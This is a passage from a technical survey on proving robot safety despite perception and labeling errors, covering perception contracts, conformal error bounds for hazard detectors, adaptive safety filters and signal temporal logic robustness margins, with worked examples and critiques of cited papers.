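$$\frac{0.99 \cdot 2}{0.99 \cdot 2 + 0.01 \cdot 106} \approx 0.65.$$

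About one report in three is false because coffee is rare, and the same arithmetic applies to rare hazards. Parac and colleagues then use the step-by-step update that Li and colleagues criticize. If the agent stays in the cell and gets the same report twice more, its belief rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96, even though it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues acknowledge the flaw but report that it made little practical difference in their experiments.

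Their agents also learn the reward machine from runs with noisy labels and a reliable signal of whether the task succeeded. An older learning method that treats every label as correct worked on the office tasks without noise but degraded badly with it. The new method weights its examples, so it can leave some noisy runs unexplained. With 80 percent reliable labels, it learned to visit up to three places in order. Performance began to fall at four and collapsed at five because runs with no labeling errors become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. Replacing probabilities with a fixed cutoff made performance sensitive to the choice of cutoff. At this noise level, a cutoff of 0.7 worked well, but 0.9 rejected every event.

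In one test with noise on all the relevant sensors, the learned machine did better than a perfect handwritten one. The handwritten machine could go directly from start to success if coffee and office appeared together. So the small chance of two simultaneous false reports added up over the episode until it ended too early. The learned machine accumulated this error more slowly.

A machine learned from runs can also omit part of the task. Parac and colleagues describe an office that the agent can reach only by way of the coffee machine. Their method would learn a machine that requires the office but leaves out the coffee, because no recorded run reaches the office without passing the coffee machine. If no training run breaks a safety rule, the learned machine can likewise omit the rule and still fit all the data.

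Learning formulas from event logs doesn't necessarily address label errors either. *Temporal Logics Over Finite Traces with Uncertainty* (Maggi, Montali and Peñaloza, 2020) defines a probabilistic temporal logic, and existing tools can learn part of it from such logs. Its probabilities describe how a run may continue, such as a 0.95 chance that a package will arrive, but don't cover the chance that the log recorded an arrival that never happened.

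## Can a contract on perception error support a safety proof?

A perception contract limits how wrong each of a detector's reports may be, whereas a confusion matrix records how often the detector is wrong. Engineers then prove that the robot stays safe whichever permitted report it receives. This is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, which divides a proof about a whole system among its components. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) divides the proof into two parts. Engineers must show that the perception module keeps to the contract and prove that the rest of the system is safe if it does.

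Let $o(x,e)$ be the module's report when the physical state is $x$ and the environment, such as the lighting, is $e$. The contract $M$ gives each state a set $M(x)$ of permitted reports. The engineers also choose an invariant $I$, a set of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe one. Two conditions must hold:

- **Coverage:** $o(x,e) \in M(x)$ for every state $x$ in $I$ and every environment $e$ under consideration.
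- **Safety:** from every state in $I$, every report in $M(x)$ makes the controller choose an action that keeps the system in $I$.

The proof is by induction. The robot starts in $I$. Coverage ensures that its next report is permitted, and safety then ensures that the next state is also in $I$, so the same argument applies at every step.

### Keeping a car in its lane

In 2022, Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, developed the approach on a simulated electric car that follows a 4-meter-wide lane by camera. A simplified version that ignores the car's heading shows the arithmetic. Let $d$ be the car's distance from the center of the lane in meters, positive to the left, and let $\hat d$ be the reported distance. At each step, the controller corrects a tenth of the reported distance:

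$$d' = d - 0.1\,\hat d.$$

The car starts within 1.2 meters of the center, and the invariant is $|d| \le 1.2$. If the contract permits errors of up to half a meter, $M(d) = [d-0.5,\ d+0.5]$, then

$$|d'| \le 0.9\,|d| + 0.1 \cdot 0.5 \le 1.08 + 0.05 = 1.13,$$

and the car stays within the invariant. The same calculation works for any error bound up to 1.2 meters.

Now suppose the network mistakes the lane on the left for the car's own, a 4-meter error. At $d = 1.2$ it reports $-2.8$, and the controller moves the car outward to 1.48. If the error persists, the car crosses the lane boundary on the fourth step. Astorga and colleagues show a similar case, in which LaneNet, a lane-detection network, found only two lanes on a three-lane road. The car satisfied its invariant at low speed but would have violated it at a higher one. A slow test drive would not have revealed the problem, but their contract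 rejects the report because it allows only reports that are safe at every speed considered.

The choice of invariant determines how much error the contract can permit. If the rule is that the car must never move away from the center, a report of $-0.05$ at $d = 0.1$ breaks it by moving the car to 0.105, and the permitted error shrinks to zero as the car approaches the center. Hsieh and colleagues applied such a rule to a combined measure of distance and heading, and found that few of the network's reports met the contract near the center, where the car is safest. Astorga and colleagues relaxed the rule to let the measure grow as long as it stays below a threshold.

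### Fitting a contract to the controller

Hsieh and colleagues used the safety condition to determine how much perception error the contract allows. They divided the car's positions and headings into 40 to 160 cells and estimated the typical bias of the reports in each cell. An optimizer then computed how far a report could lie from this typical value without breaking the invariant. The resulting contract satisfies the safety condition by construction, and the team confirmed this by running a program checker on the controller's C code.

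They then tested coverage on at least 300 simulated images per cell. In several of the smallest cells, more than 90 percent of reports met the contract. With 300 images, there is 90 percent confidence that the true share is at most 6.2 points below the measured one. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating this share as the probability that the car is safe, since the test images may not be distributed like the situations the car will meet.

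Their contracts permit a circular range of reports around the typical value, which can exclude harmless reports. Astorga and colleagues use decision trees instead. A learning algorithm proposes a tree that accepts all the harmless reports in the training data, and a solver searches for an accepted report that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the learner receives that report as a counterexample. The trees accepted practically all harmless training reports, while the circular contracts accepted 95 percent on average in regions where every training report was harmless and 51 percent elsewhere. However, the circular method produced a contract for all 40 regions, while the decision-tree method produced one for 38 or 33, depending on the features it used. Rounding errors also left some of the tree contracts without a complete proof.

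### Refining the contract and the operating conditions

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) start from the data instead. Their algorithm fits a contract that includes a chosen share of the sampled reports, then computes every state the system could reach under it. If any are unsafe, the algorithm splits the set of starting states, drops environments in which the estimates are poor, and fits a new contract. It stops when the safety condition holds or when it finds starting states from which the system must fail.

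The algorithm was applied to simulations of an aircraft landing by camera under varying brightness and sun angle, and of a drone racing through gates under varying light and fog.

| | Landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Target share of reports meeting the contract | 90% | 70% |
| Share in the sampled data | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Share during simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
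| Safe flights in accepted environments | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights in rejected environments | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

For landing, the accepted environments form an irregular region. In normal light, some sun angles make the runway too bright for the network to find its key points, but in dimmer light the same angles help. Testing brightness and sun angle one at a time could miss this interaction.

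*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from staying safe to settling near a target. For every report the contract permits, a measure of the aircraft's deviation from its path must shrink until the aircraft is close to the path. Li and colleagues found such contracts, and environments where they apply, for simulated images and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports. The contracts still have to cover only a target share of sampled reports.

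### From a report back to the possible states

A running robot doesn't know its true state, so it can't look up $M(x)$. It can use the contract in the other direction, as an inverse contract that maps a report $y$ to every state that could have produced it:

$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x : y \in M(x)\}.$$

In the lane example, a report of 0.3 meters means that the true distance is between $-0.2$ and 0.8 meters. Like a fiber, this is a set of states that the robot can't tell apart, but it also allows for changes in the environment.

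*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) trained an inverse contract on 5,000 measurements from a real quadcopter that finds a landing pad by camera. A neural network turns each estimate of the pad's position into an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. If the ellipsoid is too large, the quadcopter flies closer and measures again. It lands only when the ellipsoid fits into a box of 10 by 10 by 5 centimeters. The quadcopter landed safely in all ten runs, whereas a version that acted on every estimate without this check failed in nine.

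In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) have the controller act as if the riskiest state in the inferred set were the true one. They tested this on a simulated car that follows another car and keeps its lane, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception the car was safe in all 54, but with learned perception it was unsafe in 45. The correction made 33 of those safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8 percent on average. In the other 12, according to the logs, the true state was sometimes outside the inferred set.

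The proof also assumes that any action that keeps a riskier state safe keeps every less risky state safe. This is plausible for following distance, since braking hard enough for the nearest possible position of the car ahead is also enough if that car is farther away. It can fail when there is a hazard on each side. Suppose the lane contract permits errors of up to 1.2 meters and the reported position is zero. The car may be 1.2 meters to the left or to the right, and both states are equally risky. If the controller steers as if the car were on the left when it is on the right, the car moves from $-1.2$ to $-1.32$ and leaves the invariant. The uncorrected controller would have held its course and kept the car inside the invariant.

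Measurement-robust control builds the error bound into the controller's design. Dean and colleagues, for example, use a barrier function that allows for measurement error when the controller chooses an action. The more recent *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compresses features from a pretrained image network into a few numbers and estimates how large the resulting error can be in each physical state. It then plans the route and the feedback rule together, so that the robot meets its constraints under every error within the bound. This lets the planner choose a route through places where the camera is more informative. The method worked in simulation and on a real ground robot, but its guarantee holds only if the bounds, which come from data, are correct.

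### How much the coverage tests support

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* that a contract shifts the difficulty to proving coverage, which they don't attempt. Astorga and colleagues consider such a proof impossible for a real camera, because nobody can formally describe all the images a given physical state may produce. Engineers could prove coverage only for a modeled camera, such as the image generator of Geng and colleagues.

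The induction needs every report to meet the contract, but many measured reports did not. In the 30 landing flights of Li and colleagues, about 410 of roughly 30,000 reports violated the contract, or about 14 per flight. If violations were independent, only about one in a million flights of 1,000 reports would have none. They probably cluster, but the theorem still doesn't apply to any flight that contains one. All 30 flights were safe, and only one left the range of states that the algorithm had computed. These test results are good evidence that the landing system tolerates occasional violations, but the proof doesn't establish this.

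The chance of any violation in a 1,000-report flight stays below 1 percent if each report violates the contract with a probability below 1 in 100,000. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that the per-report probability is this low takes about 300,000 independent reports without a violation. Engineers can instead test the 1 percent limit directly, which takes about 300 flights without a violation. They can't just enlarge the contract until it includes every report, because a larger contract may permit reports that make the system unsafe.

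The confidence levels are also weakened because the statistical bound that Li and colleagues use assumes the contract was fixed before the samples were drawn. Their algorithm fits the contract to those same samples and also uses data to decide which environments to keep. Conformal prediction avoids the first problem by setting aside separate calibration data.

Coverage can also fall when conditions change. Sun and colleagues trained their inverse contract with one setting of the camera's image buffer and then increased the buffer, which made the images lag further behind the quadcopter's motion. The share of true positions outside the ellipsoid rose from 0.19 to 11.05 percent. With only about 300 measurements per test, the lower figure is imprecise, but the increase is clear. The contract still produced ellipsoids for the delayed images, without any warning, so a separate check would be needed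 to detect that it no longer applied.

### From positions to true-or-false labels

These contracts limit errors in positions and angles, which can be small enough to be harmless, but a true-or-false label is either right or wrong. For each state, a useful contract either requires the correct label or permits either one. If it permits either label in every contact state, the safety proof has to cover a detector that never reports contact.

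The contract therefore has to specify where mistakes are acceptable. For a robot that stops when a detector reports "obstacle near", it could require the report within 1 meter, forbid it beyond 2 meters and permit either answer in between. Engineers would then prove that the robot can still stop if the first report comes at 1 meter. With more than two labels, a contract can also permit harmless confusions. In the pedestrian example of Badithela and colleagues, a contract for the fastest car could permit either "pedestrian" or "object" for the first nine steps and require "pedestrian" on the tenth, but it could never permit "nothing".

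A predicate detector on latent states can have such a contract too, because the encoder and the detector together form a perception module that turns a physical situation into a label. But to determine which labels the contract permits for a test image, engineers need to know the physical distance behind that image. A simulator can supply this distance, and Sun and colleagues used a motion-capture system to obtain it. Spilled candy has no obvious distance to measure. People can label an image "spilled" or "not spilled", but those labels don't identify a region where mistakes would be harmless. A contract could instead require the detector to report a spill within a certain number of frames. Astorga and colleagues leave contracts over sequences of frames to future work.

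The safety condition is harder to transfer. Every proof above uses known equations for how the car or aircraft moves, and engineers often turn to a world model because they lack such equations. A contract on reports from real observations also doesn't cover imagined states, so engineers would need a second contract that limits how far an imagined latent state may lie from the encoding of what really happens. The transfer bound of Mootz and colleagues uses a limit of this kind, but it also needs the fiber defect, which is hard to compute for an image encoder. Leeman and colleagues use learned visual features but still express their error bounds in terms of the physical state and rely on known equations of motion.

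## What do conformal error bounds guarantee about a predicate detector?

A perception contract has to hold at every step, but tests can only estimate how often it does. Conformal prediction instead bounds how often a detector will miss a hazard, using labeled examples to choose the detector's threshold. It works for any detector, including a neural network that reads a latent state, and requires no equations of motion.

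### From held-out scores to a threshold

Suppose the detector gives each proposed action a danger score, and the filter refuses any action whose score reaches a threshold. In split conformal prediction, engineers train the detector on one part of their labeled data and use the rest, the calibration set, to choose the threshold.

Take nine held-out hazards and put the threshold at the lowest of their scores. The filter will miss a tenth hazard only if it scores lower than all nine. If all ten come from the same source, each is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance of a miss is 1 in 10. In general, with $n$ calibration hazards and a target miss rate $\delta$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where $k$ is $\delta(n+1)$ rounded down:

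$$P\big(s_{\text{new}} < s_{(k)}\big) \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \delta.$$

The argument requires the $n+1$ scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Whether the detector is good or bad, the scores are exchangeable if the hazards are drawn independently from one distribution and the engineers fix the detector before they look at the calibration set.

For the maze, Mootz and colleagues calibrated on hazards alone, a form of class-conditional calibration. About 17 percent of the recorded actions were hazards, so a threshold that only limited errors to 2 percent of all actions could have let through 12 percent of the hazards. Of the 600 calibration runs, 598 contained a suitable hazard. They drew one from each, because hazards from the same run would be too similar to count as independent draws. With a 2 percent target, $0.02 \times 599 = 11.98$, so the threshold is the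 11th smallest score and the bound is $11/599$, or 1.8 percent.

This figure is an average over new hazards and over possible calibration sets. A particular filter's true miss rate depends on which 598 hazards the engineers drew. If the scores are independent and continuous, the miss rate follows a beta distribution and falls between 1.0 and 2.8 percent for nine calibration sets in ten. It exceeds 2 percent for about a third of all calibration sets. Engineers who want 95 percent confidence that their own filter meets the target would have to use the seventh smallest score instead.

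The rule needs $k \ge 1$, and therefore at least $1/\delta - 1$ hazards. The higher confidence takes about three times as many.

| Target miss rate | Hazards needed for the average guarantee | Hazards needed for 95% confidence in one filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 2% | 49 | 149 |
| 0.2% | 499 | 1,497 |
| 0.02% | 4,999 | 14,978 |

### One score per run

These numbers apply to a single action. Suppose a run has 100 steps and the chance of accepting any hazard during the run should stay below 2 percent. By the union bound, a target of 0.02 percent per step is enough, but meeting it requires 4,999 calibration hazards. Scoring whole runs avoids this requirement.

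To calibrate their filters for the rice bottle, Kim and colleagues scored each of 50 recorded spills by the highest spill probability that the world model predicted during the action sequence that caused it. With a 12 percent target, the threshold is the sixth smallest score.

A similar idea works for runs of any length in Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*. A person watches a robot's runs and stops each one at the moment it becomes unsafe. The method keeps only this last state from each unsafe run. A run without any warning also has no warning at its last state, so

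$$P(\text{no warning in the run} \mid \text{unsafe run}) \le P(\text{no warning at its last state} \mid \text{unsafe run}) \le \delta.$$

No union bound is necessary, and 49 unsafe runs are enough for a 2 percent target.

This guarantee uses a weaker definition of success. A warning at the last state counts as a success even if it leaves no time to react, and so does a false alarm much earlier in the same run. To gain time, the person can stop runs early, or engineers can mark a state several steps before the failure as the unsafe one.

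### Calibrating from a few flagged states

Feldman and colleagues use full conformal prediction, which builds the detector and sets its threshold from the same flagged unsafe states instead of holding some out for calibration. The detector gives a warning if the current state is within distance $r$ of the nearest flagged state. To choose $r$ from $N$ flagged states, they compute the distance from each one to its nearest flagged neighbor and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k$ is $(N+1)(1-\delta)$ rounded up. With 25 flagged states and a target miss rate of 20 percent, $r$ is the 21st smallest distance. They prove that the detector warns about at least $1-\delta$ of future flagged states on average. For a symmetric distance without ties, this average is at most $1-\delta+2/(N+1)$.

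Subtracting the distance to the nearest safe state reduces false alarms without changing the bound on misses. The distance can also be measured between latent vectors, as long as the flagged states are not used to train the encoder.

One test used a simulated quadcopter that steered by camera toward a gate. A researcher watched 200 flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. The team compared four encoders for compressing the camera images, and in each of 20 trials fitted the warning system to 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights. The system's average miss rate stayed below the target with all four encoders, but the number of false alarms varied. Principal component analysis (a simple linear method) and its nonlinear variant led to fewer false alarms than a neural autoencoder trained on the same few flights or a large pretrained image model.

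### Refusals and rare kinds of hazard

The bound limits missed hazards but not false alarms. A detector that outputs random numbers can meet a 2 percent target, because its calibrated threshold accepts about 2 percent of hazards. But it also rejects about 98 percent of safe actions.

In the maze, a classifier that received only the ball's position and velocity, and so had no information about the block, refused 56 percent of safe actions under the 2 percent target. For the rice bottle, calibration set the threshold at a predicted spill probability of 24 percent for the model with touch and 2 percent for the model with only a color camera. The lower threshold caused the color-only filter to block most of the harmless pours.

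A bound on the miss rate over all hazards also allows a high miss rate for one kind. If a share $w$ of hazards belongs to that kind, an overall miss rate of $\delta$ allows a miss rate of up to $\delta/w$ within it. For example, a detector with a 2 percent overall miss rate could miss one in five hazards of a kind that makes up a tenth of the total. In the maze, the filter on the planner's latent state had this problem with the hazards caused by the block.

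Engineers can calibrate on each kind of hazard separately, but then they need 49 hazards of each kind and have to name the kinds in advance. Since the filter usually can't tell which kind it faces, it has to refuse whenever any of the thresholds requires it, so it refuses more often. Feldman and colleagues suggest the same approach for two people who disagree about what is unsafe. Each person's flagged states define a warning region, and the robot warns in either region.

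### When the robot's behavior changes

Calibration hazards are no longer exchangeable with new ones if the robot starts to meet different situations. The maze bound holds for random actions like those in the recorded data. Mootz and colleagues leave an extension to the planner's proposed actions for future work, so the theorem doesn't cover the results they measured with the planner.

Feldman and colleagues calculate how much a shift can weaken the bound. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of unsafe states. The miss rate is then at most

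$$\delta + \frac{N}{N+1}\,(2d - d^2).$$

The paper prints the corresponding inequality backwards, but its proof gives the direction used here. With 25 flagged states, a 5 percent target and $d = 0.1$, the bound rises to 23 percent. In a simulated room with pillars on both sides, the team first collected crashes only from flights that started on one side. As more test flights started on the other side, the warning system missed more crashes. When a quarter of the collected crashes came from the other side, the miss rate stayed near 5 percent for every mix of starting positions.

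Using the detector to steer the robot can itself cause a distribution shift. In one simulation, a quadcopter whose controller didn't know about the obstacles crashed in 52 percent of runs. When Feldman and colleagues made the controller treat the warning region as an obstacle, the quadcopter still crashed in 32 percent of runs, often at the obstacles' corners. If a controller stays out of the warning region, any crashes that remain are ones the detector misses.

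Leaving the original controller in charge until its planned path entered the warning region worked better. A backup controller then steered toward a recorded safe flight, and crashes fell to 14 percent. Until the first warning, the robot visits the same kinds of states as during calibration, so the bound on missed warnings still applies, but it doesn't guarantee that the backup controller will succeed.

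### Conformal bounds inside a planner

*Pixels to Proofs* combines conformal bounds with a planner that works entirely in the latent space, without receiving the physical state. Its world model encodes each image as a short vector (5 or 12 numbers in the safety tests) and adds the change since the previous image.

The team first calibrates the prediction error. If $s$ is the current latent state, $u$ the action and $s^+$ the encoding of what really happened next, the error is $e = s^+ - f(s,u)$. Its score is

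$$r = e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e,$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ describes the directions in which errors tend to be large. The conformal threshold $q$ on this score defines an ellipsoid that should contain the next error. For a plan of $T$ steps with total failure probability $\delta$, the method calibrates each step at $\delta/T$. The union bound is affordable here because every recorded transition supplies an example of a prediction error, whereas hazards are rare. A second ellipsoid marks the region that contains 90 percent of the calibration latent states, and the planner has to stay inside it because the error bounds may not hold elsewhere.

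The planner chooses a path through the latent space together with a feedback rule that corrects deviations from it. It also computes a tube of latent states around the path that the permitted errors could push the robot into. A safety classifier's score has to exceed a calibrated margin throughout the tube. The planner checks this with a linear approximation of the classifier.

The safety tests used three simulated tasks, each with 35 random starts and goals. A two-joint arm had to avoid a range of joint angles, a gripper carrying a cube had to stay below 9 centimeters, and two arms had to move a rope over an obstacle. Each table entry gives the share of runs that stayed safe, followed by the share that also reached the goal.

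| Planner | Arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| With error tube | 100% / 100% | 94% / 94% | 100% / 89% |
| Same constraints, no tube | 100% / 97% | 31% / 28% | 69% / 61% |
| Latent safety filter | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 37% / 37% |
| No safety constraint | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 54% / 54% |

Allowing for prediction error made a large difference on the cube and rope tasks. By the $3/n$ rule, 35 safe runs out of 35 are still consistent with a violation rate of up to about 9 percent. The team also tested the planner on a pair of real robot arms, but without safety constraints.

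The paper's theorem states that the real latent state stays in the tube for the whole plan with probability at least $1-\delta$. It assumes that prediction errors under the planner are exchangeable with the calibration errors, that the ellipsoids used along the planned path are large enough for the states the robot actually visits, and that the feedback rule handles every error inside them. None of these assumptions concerns the safety predicate, and the theorem doesn't establish that the states in the tube are physically safe.

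That part depends on the classifier, which the team calibrated separately with the hazard-only rule. The simulator sampled configurations that broke the constraint, rendered them as images and supplied the labels. The tube should contain the encoding of the real next image, so the classifier only has to be right about encoded images, not imagined states.

However, the bound applies to a violation drawn at random from the simulator's sample, whereas the planner selects plans that the classifier accepts. If the real state stays in the tube and the linear approximation is accurate, any violation that still occurs is one the classifier labels safe, however low its calibrated miss rate. A low calibrated rate is still useful evidence, because it means there are fewer mislabeled states for the planner to enter. To calculate the probability of a violation from that rate, engineers would also need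 to know how often the planner enters those states.

The team calibrated the prediction error on the same expert runs that had trained the models. Models usually make smaller errors on their training data, so the ellipsoids may be too small. The rope task used a calibration level of 0.4, so even if that level applies to a whole plan, the theorem guarantees only a 60 percent chance that the real state stays in the tube. The robot also replans after every step, and the theorem doesn't bound the failure probability over the whole run.

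### Bounding the long-run average

Consecutive states of a run aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. Adaptive conformal inference bounds the average error rate over time instead of giving a guarantee for the next case. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) apply this method to latent safety filters in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*.

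Before each action, their filter predicts the safety value that will result. After the action, it encodes the new observation and computes how far the prediction was too optimistic. The filter keeps a list of these shortfalls and subtracts a margin from its next prediction, chosen so that a share $\alpha_t$ of past shortfalls exceeds it. If the reduced prediction is too low, the backup policy takes over. After each step, the filter updates

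$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the shortfall exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise.

In one experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.2 and $\lambda$ was 0.05. With these values, each error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious, and each step without an error raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five has an error. Starting from 0.2, five errors in a row bring $\alpha_t$ to zero, at which point the margin becomes infinite and the backup policy takes over.

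This feedback guarantees that the average error rate over $T$ steps exceeds $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\lambda}{\lambda T}.$$

For 600 steps starting from $\alpha_1 = 0.2$, this is 2.8 percentage points. The bound doesn't require exchangeability, so it still holds when the robot's behavior or surroundings change. But it allows errors in about a fifth of the steps, and a single error could be a collision. The average also includes steps under the backup policy, so the error rate for the planner's actions can be higher.

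The filter records an error when one learned safety value is higher than another computed a moment later. It receives no information about whether the robot touched anything, so if the classifier labels a collision safe, both values can stay high and the filter records no error.

The experiments didn't test this weakness, because Huriot and colleagues trained the value function on the true distance to the nearest obstacle. They also measured safety by the learned value instead of by counting collisions. In a simulated driving task with 1,000 steps per run, the learned value was in the unsafe range for an average of 140 steps with a fixed threshold, 36 with the adaptive filter at $\alpha = 0.2$, and 20 with the adaptive filter at $\alpha = 0.1$. The car reached about one goal per run with either filter, compared with six without a filter.

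## Do quantitative margins protect a verdict against label error?

A true-or-false label doesn't record how close a state is to the boundary. If a rule requires 0.5 meters of clearance, a robot with 0.51 meters and one with 5 meters both get the label "clear". A 2-centimeter error could make the first label wrong, but not the second. Engineers can keep this information by giving each predicate a number instead of a label and computing the verdict from those numbers.

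### Signal temporal logic and the robustness value

Signal temporal logic (STL) is used to state requirements on quantities that vary over time, such as distance or speed. *Video2STL* (2026) credits it to Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic in 2004. Each predicate has the form $h(x) \ge 0$, where $h$ is a real-valued function of the state. For the clearance rule, $h(x)$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 0.5 meters. STL adds time limits to LTL's temporal operators, so $\mathcal{G}_{[0,5]}\,\text{clear}$ requires clearance from now until five steps ahead.

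Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, gave formulas of this kind a numerical value in place of a yes or no. This is the robustness value $\rho$, which Geng and colleagues bounded for their image-based controllers. Its rules follow the structure of the formula:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(h \ge 0,\ t) &= h(x_t), \\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\ t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t), \\
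\rho(\varphi \wedge \psi,\ t) &= \min\{\rho(\varphi,t),\ \rho(\psi,t)\}, \\
\rho(\varphi \vee \psi,\ t) &= \max\{\rho(\varphi,t),\ \rho(\psi,t)\}, \\
\rho(\mathcal{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi,\ t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi,t'), \\
\rho(\mathcal{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi,\ t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi,t').
\end{aligned}
$$

"And" and "always" take the minimum of their parts' robustness values, because every part must hold. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum, because one part is enough. "Until" combines the two operations. A positive robustness value means the run satisfies the formula, a negative value means the run violates it, and zero is inconclusive.

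### Why a small error stays small

Suppose a detector's estimate $\hat h$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true $h$ for every predicate in the formula at every time. Then the computed robustness value $\hat\rho$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, however long or deeply nested the formula is.

The proof builds up the formula piece by piece. For a single predicate, the claim is the assumption itself. Negation flips the sign of both values and leaves their difference unchanged. For "and", let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the true values of the two parts and $b_1$ and $b_2$ the computed ones, each within $\varepsilon$ of its counterpart. Both computed values are at least $\min(a_1,a_2) - \varepsilon$, so their minimum is too. Exchanging the roles of $a$ and $b$ gives the other direction:

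$$|\min(a_1,a_2) - \min(b_1,b_2)| \le \varepsilon.$$

The same argument works for maxima and for any number of terms, so it covers the temporal operators. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about changes in the signal itself and uses it to compute how strong a disturbance a system can tolerate.

A computed value above $\varepsilon$ therefore guarantees that the run satisfies the formula. Suppose a world model predicts distances of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.62 meters over three steps, and the robot must always stay at least 0.5 meters away. Subtracting 0.5 from each distance gives predicate values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.12, and the smallest is the computed value, $\hat\rho = 0.12$. If every predicted distance is within 0.1 meters of the real one, the true value is at least 0.02 and the plan is safe. If the errors can reach 0.15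 meters, the true value could be as low as −0.03, so the plan may be unsafe.

The allowance for error doesn't grow with the number of steps, unlike the chance that a run visits a mislabeled state. But the guarantee requires the error to stay within the bound $\varepsilon$ at every step.

A single $\varepsilon$ for all predicates makes little sense when they have different units. For example, *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) gives a cartpole rule whose robustness value is the minimum of $12 - |\theta|$ and $2.4 - |p|$, where $\theta$ is the pole's angle in degrees and $p$ is the cart's position. Engineers can instead give each predicate its own error bound and subtract that bound from the predicate's estimated value before combining the values. If they first rewrite the formula without negations,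 lowering any predicate's value can never raise the result, so they get a lower bound on the true robustness value. Each error bound only has to limit how far the detector overestimates its predicate.

The robustness value can also be too cautious. According to *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), $\rho$ never exceeds the true distance to a violation when $h$ measures distance to the boundary. But it can be smaller. For example, the formula "the ball is left of the line or it is not" can't be false. If the ball is 0.1 meters from the line, the two parts have values 0.1 and −0.1, so $\rho = 0.1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the verdict is undecided because $\rho$ is less than $\varepsilon$.

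Margins can also extend a proof about generated plans to cover deviations from them. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (Giacomarra, Paoletti et al., 2025) searches a trajectory generator's random inputs for boxes in which every input produces a trajectory that satisfies an STL formula. Sampling only from those boxes gives plans that satisfy the formula with probability 1. The predicates are exact functions of the generated trajectory, so the proof doesn't cover a robot that strays from the plan. If engineers accepted only boxes with a robustness value above $\varepsilon$, the proof would cover any deviation that changes each predicate by at most $\varepsilon$.

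### What a classifier's score measures

An estimated distance can be compared with the true distance, but the score from a spill classifier trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels has no true value to compare with, because nobody has defined how far a bag of candy is from spilling. The score also has no unit, so multiplying every score by ten leaves all the labels unchanged but turns a robustness value of 0.12 into 1.2.

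Choosing some true function $h$ after the fact doesn't help, because any such function must be negative on an unsafe state. If the classifier gives that state a score of 0.9, the error there is more than 0.9, so $\varepsilon$ must be too. The same holds for every missed hazard: $\varepsilon$ has to exceed its score. If a classifier with scores between −1 and 1 is confidently wrong about a single reachable state, almost no plan can have a margin larger than $\varepsilon$. Finding a valid $\varepsilon$ requires knowing how badly the classifier can fail, which is the problem the margin was supposed to solve.

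Even when the target is a physical distance, missing information puts a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. Suppose a latent state doesn't include the block's position, and its fiber contains one state in which the ball is 0.1 meters from the block and another in which it is 1.3 meters away. The best single estimate for both is 0.7 meters, which is wrong by 0.6 meters in each case.

### Training a margin with a limited slope

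A classifier's score also tends to jump at the boundary, because its training doesn't reward a gradual transition. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) show why this matters for latent safety filters in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*. Their earlier filter switched to a backup policy when the safety value fell too low, so it needed little more than the value's sign. A barrier filter makes the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the value from falling too fast. With a decay factor of 0.85 and a best available value of 0.4, for example, it accepts only actions that leave a value of at least 0.34. If the value stays flat until just before a failure, almost all actions look equally safe and the filter reacts too late.

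The paper proves that a smooth score leads to a smooth safety value. Let $L_\ell$ be the steepest slope of the score $\ell$, $L_f$ the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. If $\gamma L_f < 1$, the steepest slope of the safety value is at most

$$L_V \le L_\ell \cdot \max\left\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\right\}.$$

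With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L_f = 1.05$, the value is at most 1.8 times as steep as the score. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the condition fails, so the theorem gives no bound. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it shows that a smooth score is sufficient for a smooth value, but not that it is necessary.

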